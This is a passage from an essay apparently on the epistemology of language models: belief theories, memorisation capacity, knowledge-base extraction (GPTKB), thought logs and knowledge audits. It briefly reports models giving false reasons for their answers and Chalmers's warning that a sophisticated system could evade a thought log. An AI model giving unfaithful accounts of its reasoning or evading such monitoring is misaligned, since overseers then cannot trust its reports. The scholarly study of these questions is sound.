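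One reply is that the octopus's messages depend indirectly on the islands. People correct one another, retract mistakes and update reference books, and training passes some of the results on to the model. If Australia's capital had been Melbourne for the last century, the training text would have reflected that, and so would the model's answers. Reynolds calls this inherited connection derivative answerability, and says it exists only where the effects of those corrections survive text selection and training. On a reliabilist view, this connection could be enough to make a model's true beliefs about well-documented subjects count as knowledge.

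The inherited connection has limits. New facts cannot reach the weights once training ends, which is why the model could not have detected that Ruiz had resigned. Reynolds expects training on human preferences to make a model's answers suit the conversation before it makes them more accurate. To detect and correct new errors, a model needs a current source of information independent enough to expose them. Error messages provide such a source when a model writes, runs and corrects a program, but a model that only rereads its own answer may just be checking that the answer is consistent.

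Goddu and colleagues could accept all this, because a good thermometer also tracks the temperature reliably without knowing it. Reliability turns belief into knowledge only if there is a belief to start with, so the dispute again depends on the three theories of belief. But their example of the lights on the wall applies less well to a model that can act. A coding agent that changes one line to see whether a test still fails is doing more than watching a sequence. They would say that the agent is performing our task and not its own, but most people at work are also performing tasks that others set for them.

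### What an inspector cannot find inside the model

In both 2025 and 2026, the model believed that Ana Ruiz directed the museum. This belief was false in 2025, while Ruiz was away, and true in 2026, although none of the model's weights had changed. Someone who examined every weight and activation therefore could not tell whether the belief was knowledge. Even a perfect truth probe would not help, because it would show only what the model takes to be true.

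A few beliefs are exceptions. If a model believes that it has 32 layers, an inspector can check this by counting them, because the belief is about the model itself. She can also check a belief about a sum without investigating the outside world, but she does so by adding the numbers rather than by examining the network.

For everything else, an inventory of a model's internals would be a list of beliefs, or of states that resemble them, and someone would have to check each entry against the world. Even that check would not always show whether the model had knowledge. A checker who telephoned the museum in 2026 would hear that Ruiz was the director and mark the entry correct. To discover that the model was right by luck, she would also need to know that its information dated from 2024 and that Ruiz had left and returned since then. An entry recorded as knowledge therefore needs some account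 of where the belief came from, and a date after which nobody should rely on it without checking again.

Most checkers would compare the entries with an encyclopedia, which was very probably in the training text. If the encyclopedia gives the wrong year for a battle and the model learned the year from it, the model's entry will match the encyclopedia's, and the checker will mark a false belief as knowledge.

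## How many things does a model know?

There seems to be no limit to the number of things that a model, or even a person, knows.

### Beliefs nobody has thought about

In Dennett's example, most people believe that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, although they have never thought about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives another example: someone who believes there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for every larger number. Logic adds more candidates, because an "or" sentence is true if either half is. If Paris is the capital of France, it is also true that Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers notes that a system that believes p arguably has a standing belief in p-or-q for every q, which would make a complete thought log impossible.

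So-called tacit beliefs pass the usual tests for belief, though we could still refuse to count them as beliefs. Schwitzgebel asks in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* whether Cynthia, who has a few beers in her fridge, believes that there are fewer than 101 bottles in it. She would agree if asked, would be surprised to learn otherwise, and relies on it whenever she puts the shopping away.

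Neither a brain nor a file of weights can hold infinitely many separate records. As with Cynthia's Lucky Lager, representationalists can reply that a mind stores only a core of explicit beliefs and could quickly derive its other, implicit beliefs from them. Dennett, Hartry Field and William Lycan discussed this reply.

### How quick is quick enough?

Whether a mind stores a given belief may have a definite answer. But how quickly someone can derive a belief is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between what she implicitly believes and what she could work out. A woman who knows her multiplication tables can work out in a few seconds that 51 is 3 times 17, and therefore not prime. But if she has to answer at once, she may well say that 51 is prime. She has stored everything she needs and the derivation is short, yet she behaves like someone who believes the opposite.

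Schwitzgebel would say that before doing the sum she is only disposed to believe that 51 is not prime, which is different from believing it. He admits that this boundary is fuzzy too.

A tester can measure how much work a derivation takes a language model, for example by counting the tokens the model writes before it answers. The tester could allow no working, a hundred tokens or a million, and would credit the model with more implicit knowledge at each higher limit, but nothing about the model makes one of these limits the correct one.

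Some apparent beliefs do not follow from anything stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess computer whose many specific strategies lead it, nearly always, to bring its queen out early. Its programmers never gave it that rule, and the rule does not follow quickly from anything they did program. If such a pattern is enough for belief, what the system stores hardly matters, and representationalism begins to turn into dispositionalism.

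### A map of a hundred cities

Suppose a woman has memorised a map of 100 cities. Two coordinates for each city, 200 numbers in all, are enough to draw it. The map fixes the distance between every pair of cities, which makes

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 distances.

It also fixes which of any two distances is longer, for example whether Leeds is further from Bristol than York is from Hull. That makes

4,950 × 4,949 / 2 = 12,248,775 comparisons.

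She can answer any of these questions by picturing the map, unless the two distances are too similar to tell apart. It is hard to say how many facts she knows. The number could be 100, one for the location of each city, or over twelve million. It could be higher still, since the map also determines the areas of the 161,700 triangles the cities form.

The amount of information is easier to measure. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the cities lie in a square 1,000 kilometres across and she knows each coordinate to the nearest kilometre, each coordinate takes about 10 bits, and the whole layout takes about 2,000. A separate record of every comparison would take over twelve million bits. The map takes far fewer because the comparisons are not independent. But the 2,000 bits don't each count as a belief, since one of them might be the fourth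 binary digit of Hull's distance from the edge of the map, which nobody would call a belief.

David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker thought that a belief state is like a map of the whole world, and that sentences describe parts of it. "Leeds is north of Bristol" describes one part, and "York is nearer to Hull than to Bristol" describes another. In the simplest case, a person has only one such state, and asking how many beliefs she has is like asking how many facts are in a map.

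Stalnaker made this precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The content of a belief is the set of worlds in which it is true. Someone who learns that Leeds is north of Bristol rules out every world in which it is not, and she believes whatever is true in all the worlds that remain. On this account, the "or" beliefs need no extra storage, because ruling out the worlds where p is false also rules out those where p and q are both false.

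The view also allows for partial understanding. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" may be able to rule out only some of the worlds in which he isn't one. Stalnaker says such a child half believes the statement.

A map is easier to update than a list of sentences. If the woman learns that one city is further north than she thought, she moves one point. This may change all 99 distances from that city and up to 485,100 comparisons, but she does not have to work through any of them. With a list, she would have to correct each affected entry separately. But a single map cannot easily contain a contradiction, and people do contradict themselves. Lewis and Stalnaker allowed for this by letting one person have several belief states, each consistent in itself, which guide her in different situations. It is also hard to draw "there are some lakes east of the mountain" without deciding how many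 lakes there are and what shape they have.

The editing experiments suggest that a language model's knowledge is not a single map. When researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its travel advice changed to match, but its list of Rome's towers did not. If the model's knowledge were a single map, the edit would have changed both. Parts of what a model stores may still be map-like, since researchers have read the locations of places from the activations of Llama 2.

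### Logical omniscience

If a person's beliefs are whatever is true in every world in a single set of possible worlds, she believes everything that follows from them. If P and "if P then Q" are both true in every world she has not ruled out, Q is true in all of them too. Mathematical truths are true in every possible world, so she must also believe all of mathematics. On this view, believing that 1 + 1 = 2 is the same as believing that the cosine of 0 is 1. Nobody has the ability to know every necessary truth, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* calls logical omniscience, or the ability to know everything that follows from their beliefs, which it calls deductive omniscience.

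Stalnaker replied that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences. Someone can believe that "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth without believing the same of "the cosine of 0 is 1", because she may not know what "cosine" means. Few philosophers have accepted this view.

A more modest requirement would be that people believe the obvious consequences of their beliefs. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo show why this does not help. As Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, point out, nobody sensible is more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. So if A obviously entails B, a person's confidence in B, written q(B), should be at least as high as her confidence in A. But obvious steps can form a chain from A₁ to Aₙ, and then

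q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).

If each sentence in a chain follows obviously from the one before, someone who respects every step at once must be at least as confident of the last sentence as of the first, even if the last is a surprising theorem. Many proofs are chains of this kind, so she must also respect their conclusions.

Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones, to allow for people who take seriously a situation in which a theorem is false. Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that this describes such mistakes. In his view, a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate has the information he needs but fails to access it. The player is not imagining an impossible position in which his opponent's bishop cannot move.

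### Knowing for one purpose and not another

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use telephone books to explain access to information. In the early 1980s, hackers prized reverse phone books, which listed entries by number instead of by name. A reverse book contains the same information as an ordinary one, but it lets a hacker who has a number quickly find out whose it is. Memory can work the same way. Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden. If someone mentions her name, he says at once that she lives in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't think of the answer.

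It is wrong to say that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H if this implies that he can answer both questions, and wrong to deny it if this implies that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore build on Lewis and Stalnaker's idea of several belief states and index what he knows to the situation. They write an access table, with one row for each kind of question or task and an entry for the information he can immediately use there. Here is such a table for a language model with the reversal curse:

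| Situation | Information the model can use |
|---|---|
| Someone asks who Tom Cruise's mother is | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother |
| Someone asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is | Nothing relevant |
| Someone asks who her son is, and the prompt states that she is Tom Cruise's mother | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother |

The table predicts the model's answers better than "knows" or "doesn't know" would, and it is more informative than saying that the model is confused. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a man without a beard. A second witness does the opposite. Both are confused about whether the culprit had a beard, and only a table with separate rows for line-ups and sketches captures the difference between them.

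Skills fit the same format. To turn a bicycle right, a rider typically starts by steering left. Competent cyclists use this information when they ride, but most would say the opposite if asked to explain turning. Claude's addition of 36 and 59 could also have two rows, one for doing the sum and one for explaining it.

An entry in the table does not imply that the mind has stored anything explicitly. Elga and Rayo borrow Rohit Parikh's observation that a customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether it comes from a warehouse or is printed on demand. Similarly, a user who asks for the distance between two cities may not care whether the model has stored the answer or calculates it.

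Someone still has to decide how many rows the table should have. If every wording of a question gets its own row, the table is little more than a record of the model's answers and explains nothing. But a table with too few rows would miss failures like Jack's. Elga and Rayo recommend a balance, and leave open whether there is one correct table or only more and less useful ones.

They think the relation between belief and the table is too messy for a simple rule, such as that a person believes whatever appears in at least one row. They suggest attributing a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with that belief. By that standard, the model in the table is one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

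### How much fits in the weights

Researchers can estimate how much information a model can store, even if nobody can count what it knows. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of random tokens. Random strings follow no rule, so a model can predict them well only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 (2¹¹), so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704.

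A model that has memorised a string gives its tokens high probabilities, and likely tokens need only short codes. The amount a model has memorised is therefore the number of bits it saves. For N strings of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, this is

bits memorised = N × S × log₂V − bits still needed with the model's help.

As the researchers added strings, the total each model memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (Parameters are the numbers that training sets, nearly all of them weights.) Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra space did not hold memorised data.

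At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits,

or 3.6 gigabytes. That is enough for about 41 million of the random strings. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that its developers trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. It cannot have memorised more than a small fraction of that text word for word.

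The total is a rough estimate. The models that Morris and colleagues filled had at most about 20 million parameters, and better training might have fitted more into them. Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of small models. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold 0.8 gigabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites a 2024 estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

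Each unrelated yes-or-no answer takes a bit to store, so a model's capacity, whatever it truly is, limits how many of them the model can store, but not how many answers follow from what it stores. There are 10²⁰ sums of two numbers with up to ten digits each, over three billion for every bit in the estimate above. A short program can compute them all, and a model that has learned a general method of addition does not need to store the answers. For this reason, Morris and colleagues do not count the answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" as memorised just because it was in the training data, since the model may have worked it out.

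Limited capacity may even push a model towards implicit knowledge. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models got better at predicting new text only once the training set exceeded their capacity. One explanation is that a model that cannot store every example separately has to find what the examples share. With enough training text, the models were hardly more likely to complete passages they had trained on than passages they had never seen.

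### Did Claude already know the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

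One could argue that Claude knew the Riemann Hypothesis before work on the proof began. Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, already contained a precise statement of it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the main theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. Claude had presumably learned those axioms and Lean's rules, so the hypothesis followed from things it had stored.

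But the hypothesis also followed from what any student of Lean had stored, and none of them knew it was true. To count as known, then, a claim must be quick to derive. The length of a proof is a poor guide to how quickly it can be found. According to Sutherland, one independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes, but finding the right steps is usually much harder than checking them, even when there are few. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers need a while to think of "dreamt", although they have known for years how to spell it.

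Elga and Rayo describe reasoning as a series of changes to an access table. In their example, Professor Moriarty offers Dr Watson a bet on a long sentence built from "and", "or" and "not". The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see that at a glance. He attends to one small part, then to a larger part that contains it, and each time he notices something obvious that he can use in the next step. By the end he can see that the sentence is false and declines the bet. At the start, he could have recognised any of the obvious facts by attending to it, but he did not have them all available together.

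On this account, Claude could not use the hypothesis as an established result until it had worked through the steps. Before then, it might well have said that the hypothesis was probably true, as many mathematicians thought. But that would have been a true belief without a proof, which does not usually count as knowledge in mathematics.

It is less clear what came to know the hypothesis afterwards. If Claude's weights stayed fixed during the work, as they normally do, they either knew it all along or still do not. A new conversation with the same model, without the files, would have started no closer to the proof. The knower seems better described as the larger system that included the files Claude had written, much as Otto's notebook was part of what knew the museum's address. Alpöge belonged to that system too, since some of the ideas that guided the search may have been his.

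A later model that trains on news of the proof will know that the hypothesis is true the way most people do, from reading that someone proved it. Storing this fact takes very little space in the weights, and it would not enable the model to write out the proof's 17 million lines.

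## What happens when someone tries to list what a model knows?

Nobody can say how many things a language model knows, but several researchers have tried to list them. The largest attempts come from Simon Razniewski's group at TU Dresden. They question a model repeatedly and store its answers in a database, a process they call knowledge materialization. They wanted to find knowledge that ordinary tests miss because nobody thought to ask about it. GPT-4o-mini's answers, for example, included a good deal about art periods and people's hobbies, which existing databases of facts do not cover.

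### From one name to a hundred million triples

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, start from a single name, called the seed. They chose Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined a system of linked documents in 1945. The method then works as follows:

1. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about the seed, in the form of triples. A triple consists of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT).
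2. Ask the model which of the objects are names of particular things. MIT is one, but a date is not.
3. Ask for all the facts about each new name, and repeat. MIT is one step from Bush, Alan Turing is two steps away and Kyoto is three.
4. Merge duplicates. GPT-4o-mini used 788,000 different predicates, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". Software that compares the meanings of labels reduced them to 567,000.

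The prompt tells the model that a very popular subject may have 50 to 100 facts or more, and a less popular one only 5 or 10. It also tells the model to return an empty list if it does not know the subject. GPT-4o-mini returned an empty list for about half of the 5.8 million names it received.

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, August 2026) presented GPTKB 2.0, which takes its facts from GPT-5.1.

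| Model | Triples | Subjects | Running time | Cost | Triples judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 70 days | $6,992 | 92.8% |

GPTKB 2.0 is smaller and slower mainly because it checks what each name refers to. The earlier databases identified things only by their names, so the city of Munich and the film *Munich* shared an entry. GPTKB 2.0 gives each thing a number and a short description. Whenever a name comes up, a cheaper model determines whether it refers to something already in the database. This keeps apart 309 law faculties that are all called "Faculty of Law". It also reduces the listed members of the eurozone from 365 to 30. The real number is 21, and Hu and colleagues attribute the excess to the difficulty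 of separating countries from their governments.

The last column of the table makes the progress look greater than it probably was. In each case, another language model judged a sample of 1,000 triples against web search results. For GPT-4o-mini, the judge rated a further 61% as plausible, meaning the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted them. For GPTKB 2.0, the judge also saw each subject's description. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that without the descriptions, the judge rated only 80% of the triples as true. Much of the improvement over GPT-4.1 may therefore come from clearer entries rather than better knowledge.

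### Does the questioning ever end?

Hu and his co-authors stopped the runs on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 ten steps from the seed, so it was unclear whether a model would ever run out of new names. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested this on three narrower topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, a German share index. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic, in English and at a temperature of 0. All thirty runs finished within about three hours. A typical Babylon run produced about 1,700 names and 11,700 triples.

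Other models behaved very differently on Babylon. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B finished both of their runs in about an hour. Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B, a small European model, were still producing names when the researchers stopped them after 96 hours. By then Llama 4 Scout had produced about 2.5 million triples, mostly invented or off topic. One off-topic subject was the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Teuken kept adding "-mu" to the name of a Babylonian king and listed each result as a new person.

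Whether GPT-4.1-mini finished its list also depended on the language. It finished in English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Swedish, Turkish and Arabic, but not in Italian, German or French, where it kept generating slightly different names for the same things. In Italian, it went from "government of Elam" to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". The researchers found no clear link between finishing and how common a language is on the web.

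A later paper, *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, November 2026), presents a web tool that lets anyone choose a model, topic, seed and language and watch the database grow. In its tests, Llama 3.3 finished Babylon in both German and Italian in under three hours. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished in an hour in 2025, reached a six-hour limit whether or not the system merged duplicate names. Without merging, it had produced tens of thousands of triples by then. The largest run, on Germany, finished after 6.3 days with 223,237 triples. Whether a run ends therefore seems to depend on the combination of model, language and settings, and is weak evidence of how much the model knows.

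The Babylon runs finished in about 20 steps, but a run on general knowledge can go on forever if the model keeps inventing names on even one topic. Giordano and Razniewski infer that a general run has probably completed only the topics it reached at least 20 steps before the end. By this rule, the ten-step runs on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 had not completed any topic as broad as Babylon.

### Do two runs produce the same list?

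When Giordano and Razniewski repeated a run with the same settings, the lists had similar lengths. The number of names in the Babylon runs typically varied by about 12% around the average. The names themselves agreed less well. The researchers measured this with

overlap = names in both lists / names in either list,

which averaged 0.33 for Babylon. Two lists of 1,700 names with an overlap of one third share 850 names, or half of each list.

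Some of the disagreement is only in wording, as with "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". The researchers therefore also counted a name as matched if software that compares meanings found a near-synonym in the other list. On this measure, 58% of the names had a match. They conclude that the knowledge is consistent but variably expressed. But wording seems to be the smaller part of the problem, since about four names in ten had no close match. In one pair of runs, 1,060 names appeared only in the first list, and just 152 of them had a near-synonym in the second.

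Names were usually missing because the second run had never reached the name that led to them. Even for subjects that a run did reach, the number of facts could vary widely. The model gave between 14 and 40 triples about King Hammurabi. It gave seven about the Celestial Bull, a mythical beast, in two of the ten runs and none in the other eight. Overlap was higher for well-known subjects, at 0.51 for the most popular quarter of the names compared with 0.22 for names that are not in Wikidata.

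The researchers also varied the Babylon runs in other ways:

| Difference between the runs | Overlap | Names with a close match in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 58% |
| Seed | 0.33 | 58% |
| None, but at a temperature of 1 | 0.32 | 57% |
| Model (only those that finished) | 0.27 | 50% |
| Language (translated into English) | 0.06 | 28% |

The seeds ranged from Hammurabi to the *tamkaru*, a kind of merchant. The choice of seed made no difference to the results, but they varied greatly with the language. Among the runs that finished, the Turkish one had 412 names and the Russian one had 6,016. Machine translation accounts for some of the disagreement in wording, but probably not for such large differences in length.

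One remedy is to combine runs. The researchers kept only the names that three runs had in common and compared them with the names common to three other runs. The share with a close match rose to 75%, but each combined list had only about 560 to 690 names, well under half of what a single run produces.

### Auditing the list

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined the database built from GPT-4.1. About 75% of its triples were true, whereas the model scores 90% on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. The comparison is loose because MMLU is multiple-choice, so the right answer is always among the options. More surprisingly, accuracy did not fall as the questions moved away from the seed towards more obscure subjects.

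The auditors examined 50 triples they could not verify. Thirty-two had the wrong object, nine had a subject that was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent, and nine had a dubious predicate. One of the dubious predicates was "has method", which linked the television series *Connections* to tt0078588, its number in an online film database.

Many facts were in the database in only one direction. Marriage is mutual, but only 16% of the marriage triples had a counterpart with the spouses reversed. When the auditors asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing counterparts, it gave the right spouse in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13% and made something up in the rest. So incomplete questioning does not explain most of these gaps, which look like the reversal curse on a large scale. Filling the gaps by logic would produce a better database of marriages but a worse record of what GPT-4.1 knows, since it would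 include answers that the model cannot give.

The database can also be used to answer questions about a model that the model itself answers badly. When the auditors asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knows, it replied that it doesn't know any, but the database has entries for 1.2 million. ChatGPT also said it would know of more men than women, but the database has 1.16 women for every man among people whose gender it lists. Americans account for 31.5% of the nationalities in the database, and Indians for 3.6%.

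### Epistemic twins

Razniewski and his colleagues call such a database an "epistemic twin" of the model. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) contrasts it with benchmarks and with research on a model's mechanisms, both of which require researchers to know what they are looking for. Giordano and colleagues explain the proposal as one in which developers would eventually release a twin with each model as a standard auditing aid. Developers already publish model cards, which are short documents about a model's intended uses and limitations. With a twin, a journalist could look up a model's claims about a politician, or count its claims about a whole country, without querying the model.

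A twin can miss facts that another prompt might bring out, so the researchers call it only a lower bound on what a model knows. But a twin can also contain duplicates and falsehoods. Hu and colleagues found separate entries for "Elbe", "River Elbe", "Elbe River" and other versions of the name. GPT-4o-mini also added new numbers to real names, producing characters such as Agent 71 and Agent 72. The number of triples is therefore not a lower bound on the number of facts a model knows unless someone first removes the duplicates and falsehoods.

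How much a model leaves out is also hard to measure. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) ask models for everything they know about 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia and compare the answers with about 110 triples per subject, which another model extracted from Wikipedia and other web pages. This measures how much of the published information a model repeats, but it cannot show whether a model that omits a fact doesn't know it or just didn't mention it. Prompts that asked models to be more thorough or more careful had little effect. Requiring a standard format made the statements more accurate but reduced how much they covered.

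### What a triple records

For a dispositionalist, each triple records a single disposition, which is what the model writes when asked for all its facts about a subject in a certain language and format. Schwitzgebel's belief* requires much more, including that the model state the proposition consistently and use it in other contexts. The seven triples about the Celestial Bull fail even the consistency requirement. A twin would suit this theory better if each triple came with the number of runs and languages in which it appeared.

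An interpretationist would ask why the model produced each triple. The number of facts GPT-4o-mini gave about a subject clustered around 10 and 50, and both numbers appear in the prompt. The model may therefore have produced some triples to reach the expected number. This explains the appearance of Agent 72 better than a belief in Agent 72 does.

A representationalist would want to know what is inside the model, which the database does not show. GPT-4o-mini gives the Elbe's length as 1,094 km three times and 1,091 km twice, under different names for the river. It might have stored both figures separately, or stored only a rough length and guessed the last digits each time. Similarly, the Turkish list of Babylonian names may be short because the model has trouble expressing facts in Turkish, not because it lacks them.

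Hu and colleagues use the term "knowledge base" because it is customary, but say that "belief base" would be equally appropriate. Fierro and colleagues turned five definitions of knowledge into tests, and Hu and colleagues think their database fits the one based on Williamson, in the version without a truth requirement.

The triple format leaves a lot out because each triple has room for only two things and one relation between them. To record that Chemnitz is 75 km from Dresden, GPT-5.1 put one of the cities into the predicate and wrote (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km). Hu and colleagues say that many of the 207,633 predicates in GPTKB 2.0 arose this way. A triple also has no separate place for a date, a degree of confidence or a condition. Sentences such as "The museum is free on Sundays unless there is a special exhibition" and "Either Anna or Ben has the key" do not fit.

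The method also covers only subjects with proper names, because the prompt includes an instruction to return nothing about anything else. The database can therefore have an entry for Louis Pasteur but is not meant to have one for fermentation. The database also leaves out know-how almost entirely. Someone worried that a model could help culture a dangerous virus might find the virus's name and discoverer there, but not whether the model can take a user through the steps.

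Prose avoids some of these problems because it can give conditions, dates and reasons. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that a model wrote without looking anything up. But claims in prose are harder to search or count than triples in a table, and people who check the articles have to break them into separate claims.

### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes a different kind of list, a thought log, which would record a system's goals as well as its beliefs. These would be identified from the system's internal workings instead of by asking it questions. In his example, the log of a chess program would list the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. A fuller log could also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to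 it and note the mechanism responsible.

A complete log would be impossible because it would have to include endless beliefs of the form "p or q", so Chalmers suggests three ways to limit it to a finite list. The log could include only occurrent attitudes, such as the judgement about the queen. This is the neatest solution, but it would leave out standing beliefs, and so nearly everything a model knows. The log could instead include the most significant attitudes on some scale, but someone would have to choose the scale. Or the system could search for all the attitudes that meet a certain criterion, such as beliefs about the user's health.

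No existing method can produce such a log, and Chalmers goes through the main candidates:

- Causal tracing could log only facts that someone had chosen in advance. It also seems sensitive to words more than concepts, since it handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. So far it applies only to beliefs.
- Probes usually need separate training for each proposition, and the researchers must already know when that proposition is true. This is easy for the squares of an Othello board and much harder for most real questions. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals without some independent way of knowing what the system's goals are.
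- Sparse autoencoders can turn up things that nobody was looking for, which a thought log needs. Running one on every token would give a log of the active features. But these are mostly concepts, and he thinks it is out of the question that every proposition has a feature of its own.
- The reasoning that some models write out before answering is already in sentences, and may mention goals and probabilities. If it were accurate and complete, it could serve as a thought log. But he cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others in which models often gave false reasons for their answers. Written reasoning is also likely to omit important attitudes, and it is of little help with models that do not reason in this way.

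Chalmers expects the project to take decades. He also warns that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade a thought log.

### From activations to sentences

In 2024, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt made partial progress from identifying concepts to identifying propositions. They gave a model short descriptions of people and where they live. One probe identified the names in the model's activations, and another identified the countries. A third matched names to countries using the markers that link a thing to its properties in the model. Together the probes produced statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Chalmers finds this suggestive and thinks researchers might combine the method with sparse autoencoders to cover more concepts. But the method handles only the kinds of statement it was designed for, and it reads information in the model's current input rather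 than in its weights.

Other researchers use a second language model as the reader. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained models called activation oracles. An oracle takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary English, and outputs an answer in English. Some oracles could recover biographical facts that researchers had trained into a model, even when the text that model was processing did not mention them. In three of four tests, the best oracles did at least as well as every other method the researchers compared.

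An oracle can answer questions that nobody planned for when training it, but someone still has to choose the question and the text that the model being studied processes. The oracle is also a language model, so if it reports that the other model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, it may have found this in that model's activations, or it may be repeating a fact from its own training.

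## Can a model's knowledge be audited without a complete list?

An auditor starts with a question anyway, so having to choose one first is not the drawback for her that it is for anyone compiling an inventory. She might ask whether a model knows a particular thing, such as a step in making a nerve agent, or anything in an area, such as culturing dangerous viruses. She might also want to certify that the model does not know the step, perhaps because the developer claims to have removed that knowledge.

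### Three audit questions

Ignorance is the hardest of these to establish. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as encoding a fact if it can reproduce the fact in at least one setting that resembles its training text, such as a Wikipedia article cut off just before the answer. The paper counts the model as knowing the fact if it correctly answers every question in a set that varies the wording and includes reversed questions. One success is therefore enough to show that a model encodes a fact, but to show that it doesn't, an auditor would have to see it fail in every setting that might bring the fact out, and nobody can list all of those.

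Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of them, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25–33%. An auditor who asked only ordinary questions would have reported many stored facts as missing. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly.

Repeated failure is still some evidence of ignorance. Suppose a model reveals a dangerous step once in every 1,000 tries on average. The chance that it gets through a test of 1,000 tries without revealing the step is

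0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

yet someone who tries 10,000 times will almost certainly get it. The calculation also covers only the kind of prompt that the auditor used, and a different kind might work far more often.

An auditor can show that a model knows something in an area by finding one fact it knows. She can also estimate how much it knows by sampling questions, as an exam does. But to report that it knows nothing in the area, she would have to show that it doesn't know any of the facts there, including ones she has never heard of.

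The three theories of belief call for different evidence:

| Theory | The model knows this | It knows something in this area | It does not know this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | It gives the right answer and acts on it in most fair conditions | It does so for at least one fact in the area | It fails in all realistic conditions, and nothing is masking the knowledge |
| Interpretationism | The best explanation of its behaviour includes the belief | The best explanation of its work in the area includes at least one such belief | The best explanation leaves the belief out, and is better than any on which the model is hiding it |
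| Representationalism | It has an internal state with that content and uses it | It has and uses at least one such state about the area | It has no such state, in any form that the network could use |

It is especially hard to show that a model doesn't know something on the representationalist view, because a probe that finds nothing may have targeted the wrong layer or the wrong pattern.

### Hidden knowledge

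Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models have more factual knowledge inside them than they express. They measure knowledge by whether a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

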